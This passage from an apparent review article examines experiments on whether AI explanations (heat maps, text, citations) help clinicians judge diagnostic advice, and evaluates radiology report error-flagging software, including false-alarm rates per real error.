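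RSNA presents the experiment as a warning about overreliance. The main evidence is that physicians with boxes agreed with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The 2.5-point difference in accuracy under wrong advice could easily be chance, because each physician saw only two wrong suggestions. Every physician had one of the two explanations, so the experiment can't show whether boxes are better or worse than a diagnosis with no explanation.

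Both groups rarely corrected the software, though the rate varied with the X-ray. When the advice named congested blood vessels instead of pneumonia in the right upper lung, 24 of 45 physicians still diagnosed the pneumonia. When it named a lung nodule and left out a rib fracture, only 8 of 58 found the fracture. Even when the advice was right, barely half of the physicians reported that fracture. Wrong advice probably does the most harm when the correct finding is hard to see, and neither kind of explanation pointed to the correct finding in those cases.

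### Models that were biased on purpose

A clinician could in principle discount software's advice if an explanation shows that the software relied on something irrelevant. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave clinicians unusually blatant examples of such explanations. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short case histories with chest X-rays of patients whose lungs were failing, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

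All participants first judged two cases without AI. They then saw three cases with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had biased. Half the participants also saw heat maps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted bones, whose density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs.

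Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. Adding the published changes gives these figures:

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The difference (2.3 points before rounding) has a confidence interval from -2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have helped a little or done slight harm. They didn't restore the lost accuracy, but they also didn't increase overreliance, unlike the text explanations in Kayser's experiment.

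These heat maps were nearly faithful explanations, since they highlighted the signs of age that the model relied on. Someone who knew how to read them could have seen that the prediction had nothing to do with the lungs. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. A clinician who sees a heat map over the collarbones has to infer that the model used the patient's age. A sentence saying so might have worked better, but the trial tested only images.

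### Different layouts for a conversational system

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied how a conversational AI system explained its diagnoses and how often those diagnoses were wrong. Twenty-two general practitioners each judged 40 cases of lung disease. They read each case for up to 90 seconds, saw the system's diagnosis and explanation, and then chose one of three answers. The explanation was a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or text with the important words highlighted.

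The layout had no significant effect on accuracy, which ranged from 95.5% with flowcharts to 97.3% with decision trees, a difference of about four answers out of 220 per layout. With accuracy this close to the maximum, even a useful explanation could have raised it only slightly. Every condition included an explanation, so the result doesn't mean that explanations make no difference.

The physicians got 97.5% of cases right with the more reliable version of the system and 95.5% with the less reliable one. They may have been good at catching the system's errors, or the wrong suggestions may have been few or obvious. Chu and colleagues don't report how many suggestions were wrong or how accurate the physicians were on those cases, so readers can't calculate *F* and *C*.

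The layout of the explanations affected physicians' speed and trust. Physicians took longest with flowcharts, an average of 106 seconds compared with 88 for tables. They trusted highlighted text most (4.17 out of 5) and tables least (3.02), although they were right about equally often with both.

### Something to check

These experiments disagree partly because their designs differed. Spitzer's team changed the advice along with the explanation, Prinster's experiment had no group without explanations, and Chu's cases were too easy. Participants ranged from medical students to radiologists with an average of 13.6 years in medicine. But the results also fit the more general idea that an explanation helps clinicians tell right advice from wrong if it makes a claim that they can check and that is more likely to be true when the advice is right. This is an interpretation, because none of the experiments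 set out to vary how easily clinicians could check an explanation.

A radiologist can check the sentence about the omitted pneumothorax in the example pair against the image. An explanation that the draft "does not fully reflect the clinical picture" might sound just as professional, but it would give the radiologist no specific finding to look for.

Length doesn't make an explanation easier to check. One of Spitzer's cases was a woman with a mass behind a blind eye and signs of cancer elsewhere. GPT-4's step-by-step explanation correctly named a melanoma of the eye that had spread, but its reasons mostly repeated facts from the case description in a different order. Under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", it stated that surgeons had removed the eye. That was also in the description, and it didn't confirm the diagnosis because no laboratory result was given. A radiologist who checked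 these reasons against the description would find that they matched, but they would probably have matched just as well if the diagnosis had been wrong.

Text together with a heat map is easier to check, because the text names a finding and the map shows where the software found it. This could be why Kayser's participants did best with both. A mismatch between the two may also warn clinicians that the advice is wrong. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, however, the heat maps were plainly in the wrong place, yet they hardly helped. One possible reason for the difference is that Kayser's team asked participants after every X-ray how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the AI was right, and doubled the pay of the best-performing fifth. Busy clinicians have no such prompt to examine a heat map.

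### Explanations that are just as good when the advice is wrong

Even an explanation that a clinician can check is useless for this purpose if it passes the check equally often for right and wrong advice. Suppose that software is right 80% of the time, and that 90% of its explanations seem sound to a radiologist whether it is right or wrong. After reading a sound explanation, the radiologist should still put the chance that the advice is right at 80%. If only 30% of the explanations for wrong advice seem sound, the chance rises to

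$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.92$$

and after an unsound explanation it falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.14), or about 0.36. The radiologist then has good reason to follow the advice in one case and reject it in the other. A language model that writes equally convincing reasons for anything destroys this difference, and radiologists who are more persuaded by every explanation will follow more advice of both kinds.

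Kayser's results follow this pattern for heat maps. When the quality of the heat map didn't match the correctness of the suggestion, accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation. Wrong suggestions usually came with less correct explanations, but the researchers picked cases to cover the range of explanation quality as evenly as possible, so mismatches were probably more common in the study than they would be in a clinic. The text explanations may therefore do less damage in ordinary use than they did in the experiment.

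In Spitzer's step-by-step group, GPT-4 never gave a correct explanation for a wrong diagnosis, so a radiologist who recognized an explanation as correct could have been sure the diagnosis was right. Yet the radiologists followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was incorrect (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%). They seem to have judged the diagnosis rather than the reasoning, which fits the finding that they rejected wrong diagnoses about as often when they had hardly any explanation to read.

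### Citations as evidence

A link to a published source seems to give physicians a claim they can check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. The physicians answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited. They rated whether each source supported the model's answer and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

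Because the researchers had recorded the unaided answers, they could look only at cases where the advice might change the outcome. When the physician was wrong and the model right, physicians switched to the right answer in 64.3% of cases. When the physician was right and the model wrong, they kept their answer in 64.6%. Both rates depended heavily on whether they thought the sources supported the model:

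| Physician's view of the sources | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

On questions that three physicians had rated, the model was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them saw support for its answer in at least one source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A source can support a statement about a disease without showing that the patient has that disease, so a physician can check the citation properly and still reach the wrong answer.

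The table doesn't prove that the citations caused the difference, because the researchers didn't assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random. A physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The 34.8% is also based on only 23 decisions. An experiment could measure how much the sources contributed by showing physicians the same answer with and without them.

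### Who can do the checking

Some readers don't know enough to check an explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with AI. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that some saw explanations written by a language model, while others saw heat maps, similar images or just a prediction with the software's confidence. Written explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right, more than any other kind did, but also misled them when it was wrong. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training.

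General clinical training may not be enough to check the explanation attached to a report score. An emergency physician who reads that a draft report omits a small pneumothorax knows what that means for the patient but may not be able to find the thin line of air on the X-ray. A physician who can't find it has to accept or reject the explanation on trust, while a chest radiologist can check it against the image.

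## Explained error flags in everyday report checking

Some hospitals already use software to check radiology reports in daily work, mostly reports that radiologists wrote themselves. The software either flags an error or lets the report through, which amounts to a very coarse score, and sometimes it adds an explanation. This is the closest clinical use to an explained report score, and the evidence concerns the text of reports rather than diagnoses.

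### From report to decision

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, propose a typical workflow:

1. The radiologist finishes a report.
2. A language model reads it in the background.
3. If the model detects no error, the report goes straight to signing.
4. If it detects one, it highlights the words and suggests a correction.
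5. The radiologist accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion.
6. The radiologist signs the report.

Their model also explains why the highlighted words are wrong. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a screen for the fifth step. It shows the findings and impression on the left and the alleged error and explanation on the right, and the reader accepts or rejects the flag with one click. Both teams tested their software on archived reports, so no decision affected a patient.

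Most of this software reads only the report. It can flag a pneumothorax that the findings section mentions and the impression omits, but not one that the radiologist never saw.

In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) give a small language model the report and an image classifier's scores for nine findings. If the score for effusion is high but the report doesn't mention it, the model flags the disagreement. The flag names the finding and the kind of disagreement but gives no reasons. The model classified 98.5% of 524 test pairs of reports and scores correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program that searched for keywords and negations. However, the researchers had deliberately paired the reports with scores from other patients' X-rays and used automatic rules to set the right answers. The test shows that the model reads reports well, but it doesn't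 measure how many real omissions the model would catch.

### An evaluation on 140,000 reports

The largest evaluation with explanations is *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, which used 95,582 reports from one hospital in Yunnan, China, and 44,839 from another. Two senior radiologists labeled errors detectable from the text, such as a wrong side or an impression that contradicts the findings. At the first hospital, 4.6% of reports had at least one such error.

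The researchers compared five language models on 10,000 reports and chose Qwen3 for the rest. At the first hospital, it flagged 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of the reports it flagged contained an error. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the error-free reports. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for each kind of error and for error-free text, was 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the second.

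Qwen3's 99% detection rate may be somewhat too high. Each of the two senior radiologists would have needed nearly 2,200 hours to label both collections at the pace of the fastest radiologist in the study, 55.8 seconds per report. They must have missed some errors, and any that Qwen3 also missed would have inflated its detection rate.

Three other radiologists and Qwen3 also searched 300 reports that all contained errors. Qwen3 found and correctly categorized 320 of the 335 errors, while the radiologists did so for 152 to 223. A radiologist who noticed an error but put it in the wrong category got no credit. Qwen3 took 5.8 seconds per report and the radiologists took 56 to 68, but they worked separately, so these times don't show how long radiologists would take when using Qwen3.

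The radiologists saw no flags or explanations while they searched for errors. They rated the explanations afterwards, giving them an average of 4.57 out of 5. Explanations of factual errors, such as a wrong side or unit, scored 4.63, and explanations of omissions and contradictions scored 4.49. Nobody recorded how often a radiologist would have accepted a flag, or how long it took to check one. The rated explanations seem to have come from the 300 reports with real errors, so the ratings give little idea of how convincing Qwen3's explanations of false alarms are, which matters most for a radiologist deciding whether to dismiss a flag.

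### RadCLARE: corrections without stated reasons

Union Hospital in Wuhan put *RadCLARE* into daily use in July 2023. A few seconds after a radiologist submits a report, a pop-up window shows any errors. The software colors the doubtful words and suggests a correction, but the published description mentions no explanation. Many of the flags are clear enough without one. For example, if a radiologist types "left lung business" because the Chinese words for "business" and "upper lobe" sound alike, the correction makes the mistake obvious.

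In the year before the software arrived, 4.19% of 571,264 reports contained an error of the kinds it looks for. In the 16 months afterwards, 0.85% of 873,030 reports did. In a questionnaire, 44 of 46 radiologists were satisfied with the software and 42 felt it reduced stress. Several told the developers they had become more careful about such errors, so the software may have prevented some mistakes as well as catching others.

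Because everyone at the hospital got the software at once, the comparison can't separate its effect from other changes over the same period. The developers also say they could not review all 1.4 million reports by hand, so how they counted the errors is unclear. If they used RadCLARE, both error rates leave out the errors it can't detect.

The baseline rate is also hard to reconcile with the test in which RadCLARE found 437 of 506 errors. The published accuracy of 87.3% is consistent with 506 of the 1,000 test reports having an error and 494 having none. At the baseline rate of 4.19%, a random sample of 1,000 reports would include only about 42 with errors. Either the test sample was unusual, or the baseline rate leaves out most errors. A real improvement is still likely, but its size is uncertain.

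The benefit, whatever its size, can't be due to explanations if the flags had none. The questionnaire also shows that radiologists can be almost unanimously satisfied with flags that have no explanations, at least when most of the errors are spelling mistakes.

### How many explanations for each real error

RadCLARE raised 58 false alarms in its test, or one for every seven or eight real errors it found. That ratio depends on half the test reports having an error. When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms for each real error.

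Suppose a radiologist checks 1,000 reports, of which 10 contain an error. The software flags 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 990, which is 99 reports. If each flag has one explanation, the radiologist reads 108 explanations to find 9 errors, or 12 for each. In general the number is

$$\frac{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}{\pi s} = 1 + \frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi s}$$

where π is the share of reports with an error, *s* the share of those reports that the software flags and *f* the share of error-free reports that it flags by mistake. With *s* at 90%, the number of explanations per real error is:

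| False-alarm rate | 1% of reports have an error | 5% | 15% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 6.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last column shows why tests on reports with inserted errors can be misleading. When half the reports have an error, all three programs look about equally good. RadCLARE wrongly flagged 58 of the 494 error-free reports in its test, or 12%. If 4.19% of the hospital's reports had errors and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, 1,000 ordinary reports would produce about 36 correct flags and 110 false alarms.

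### Several passes to cut false alarms

Kim's team tried to reduce this burden by dividing the work among several prompts. In the simplest version, a language model checks the whole report for errors in one pass. In the second, a cheaper model first removes headers, technical notes and other potentially confusing text. The third adds a pass in which the language model rechecks each alleged error against the full report.

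One report noted no masses in the low pelvis but metastases in the pelvic bones. The first two versions flagged this as a contradiction, while the third correctly distinguished the pelvic cavity from the bones.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, used a single pass on 800 real emergency reports. Their prompt asks the model to state the cause of each error. These are the results of both studies, with one flag per report:

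| Software | Reports | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Flags per real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, one pass | 1,000 | 12 | 179 | 15.9 |
| Two passes | 1,000 | 13 | 151 | 12.6 |
| Three passes | 1,000 | 14 | 74 | 6.3 |
| Shen and colleagues | 800 | 117 | 90 | 1.8 |

The three-pass version had a lower false-alarm rate, flagging about 7.5% of error-free reports compared with roughly 13% in the emergency study, but its users would have to read more than three times as many explanations per real error. The emergency reports had not yet gone through senior review, and at least 15% had an error. Kim's team used archived reports and excluded those that physicians had already marked as erroneous. A hospital that wants radiologists to read fewer explanations of false alarms might therefore gain as much by running the software on unreviewed drafts as by improving the model.

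The three versions found similar numbers of errors, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the extra passes did not reduce error detection. However, the reviewers checked only flagged reports, so any errors that all three versions missed are unknown. The share of flags that were right also depended on the model, falling from 15.9% to 8.1% when the researchers replaced o3 with the smaller o4-mini in the three-pass version.

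To estimate the labor involved, the team assumed that a radiologist spends 30, 60 or 120 seconds on each flagged report. At 60 seconds, finding one real error takes about 16 minutes with one pass and 6 minutes with three. They caution that the remaining false alarms may take longer to check, because the extra passes remove the easy ones. Of 30 false alarms sampled from the three-pass version, 16 were about clinically acceptable wording and 13 were about discrepancies that the text didn't support.

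A good explanation could make a flag quicker to check. If it quotes the two statements about the pelvis, a radiologist can see within seconds that they don't conflict. Kim and colleagues call it essential to display the explanation beside the flag to reduce review effort. That design is sensible, but every flag in their study had an explanation, and they did not measure review times.

Shen and colleagues judged that 17 of the 90 false alarms in their study could have improved the report, for example by adding a detail from the findings to the impression.

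### Missed errors and wrong reasons

Detection is much weaker in some studies. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, inserted one error into each of 1,024 reports. With a plain prompt and no examples, GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the errors and Llama 3.3 detected 54.0%. Both did worst on physical impossibilities, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain, and GPT-4.1 caught only 34% of such errors in MRI reports. Neither model is current, and better prompts might have helped. Every report had an error, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

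Zhou and colleagues had better results with real mistakes by radiologists. DeepSeek-R1 detected 83% of 120 errors, about as many as radiologists did, and wrongly flagged 3% of 100 error-free reports. At those rates, if 1% of reports had an error, a radiologist would read between four and five explanations for each error detected. A senior radiologist judged 95% of DeepSeek-R1's corrections to be right. But the researchers used language models, including DeepSeek-R1, to help find the errors for the answer key. Although a senior radiologist made the final decisions, the key was probably less likely to include errors that DeepSeek-R1 tends to miss.

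A correct flag can also have an incorrect explanation. In *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025), one reader of GPT-4o's feedback on breast imaging reports commented that GPT was correct but its reason was not, because neither of the two terms it compared was more specific than the other. Akinci D'Antonoli's team asked the models to name the kind of error, but not to explain it. When GPT-4.1 detected a physical impossibility in a CT report, it named the right category only 35% of the time.

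Radiologists may accept such flags anyway, because they can see the mistake once the software points to the sentence. A high acceptance rate would then show that the flags were useful, but reveal little about the explanations.

### No trial of the explanation alone

As with explained diagnoses, a direct test would show clinicians identical flags with and without explanations. The closest study is a small randomized one in *CARE* (2026), which tests software that marks possible omissions and invented statements in medical summaries. Three clinicians took part, all co-authors of the paper. The flags raised the clinicians' own detection of errors by 9.9 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. When 70 edited summaries were rechecked with GPT-5, editing had reduced omissions by about 12 points in both arms. The researchers did not record which flags the clinicians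 accepted, and they tested the flags as a whole without varying an explanation.

None of the other studies varied it either:

| Study | What the software gives with a flag | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* | explanation | software and radiologists |
| *RadCLARE* | highlighted words and a correction | reports before and after its introduction |
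| Kim and colleagues | explanation | one, two and three passes |
| Shen and colleagues | cause of the error | models and radiologists |
| Zhou and colleagues | analysis and a correction | models and human readers |
| Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues | category of error | two models |
| Cheng and colleagues | kind of disagreement and finding | a language model and keyword rules |

These studies can show that software finds errors, and sometimes that radiologists like its explanations, but not that an explanation helped anyone decide whether a flag was right. Zhou and colleagues suggest that explanations build trust and improve decisions, but they tested neither effect.

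The same gap exists for scores of AI-drafted reports. Four searches of PubMed and arXiv in late 2026 found no trial that gave clinicians the same report grade with and without its explanation, though one could exist elsewhere. Corbière and colleagues name a reader study as the next step for RadMatch. One group in such a study would need to see the error count without the record of findings to isolate the explanation's effect.

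For error flags, the experiment would be fairly easy to set up. Kim's software already stores the explanation separately from the error, so researchers could hide it for a random half of the flags and record each decision and how long it took. They would need many reports, because the three-pass version found only 14 real errors in 1,000. At that rate, about 29,000 reports would provide 200 real errors for each half and about 2,100 false alarms in total. The hospital in Wuhan produced about 55,000 reports a month while using RadCLARE.
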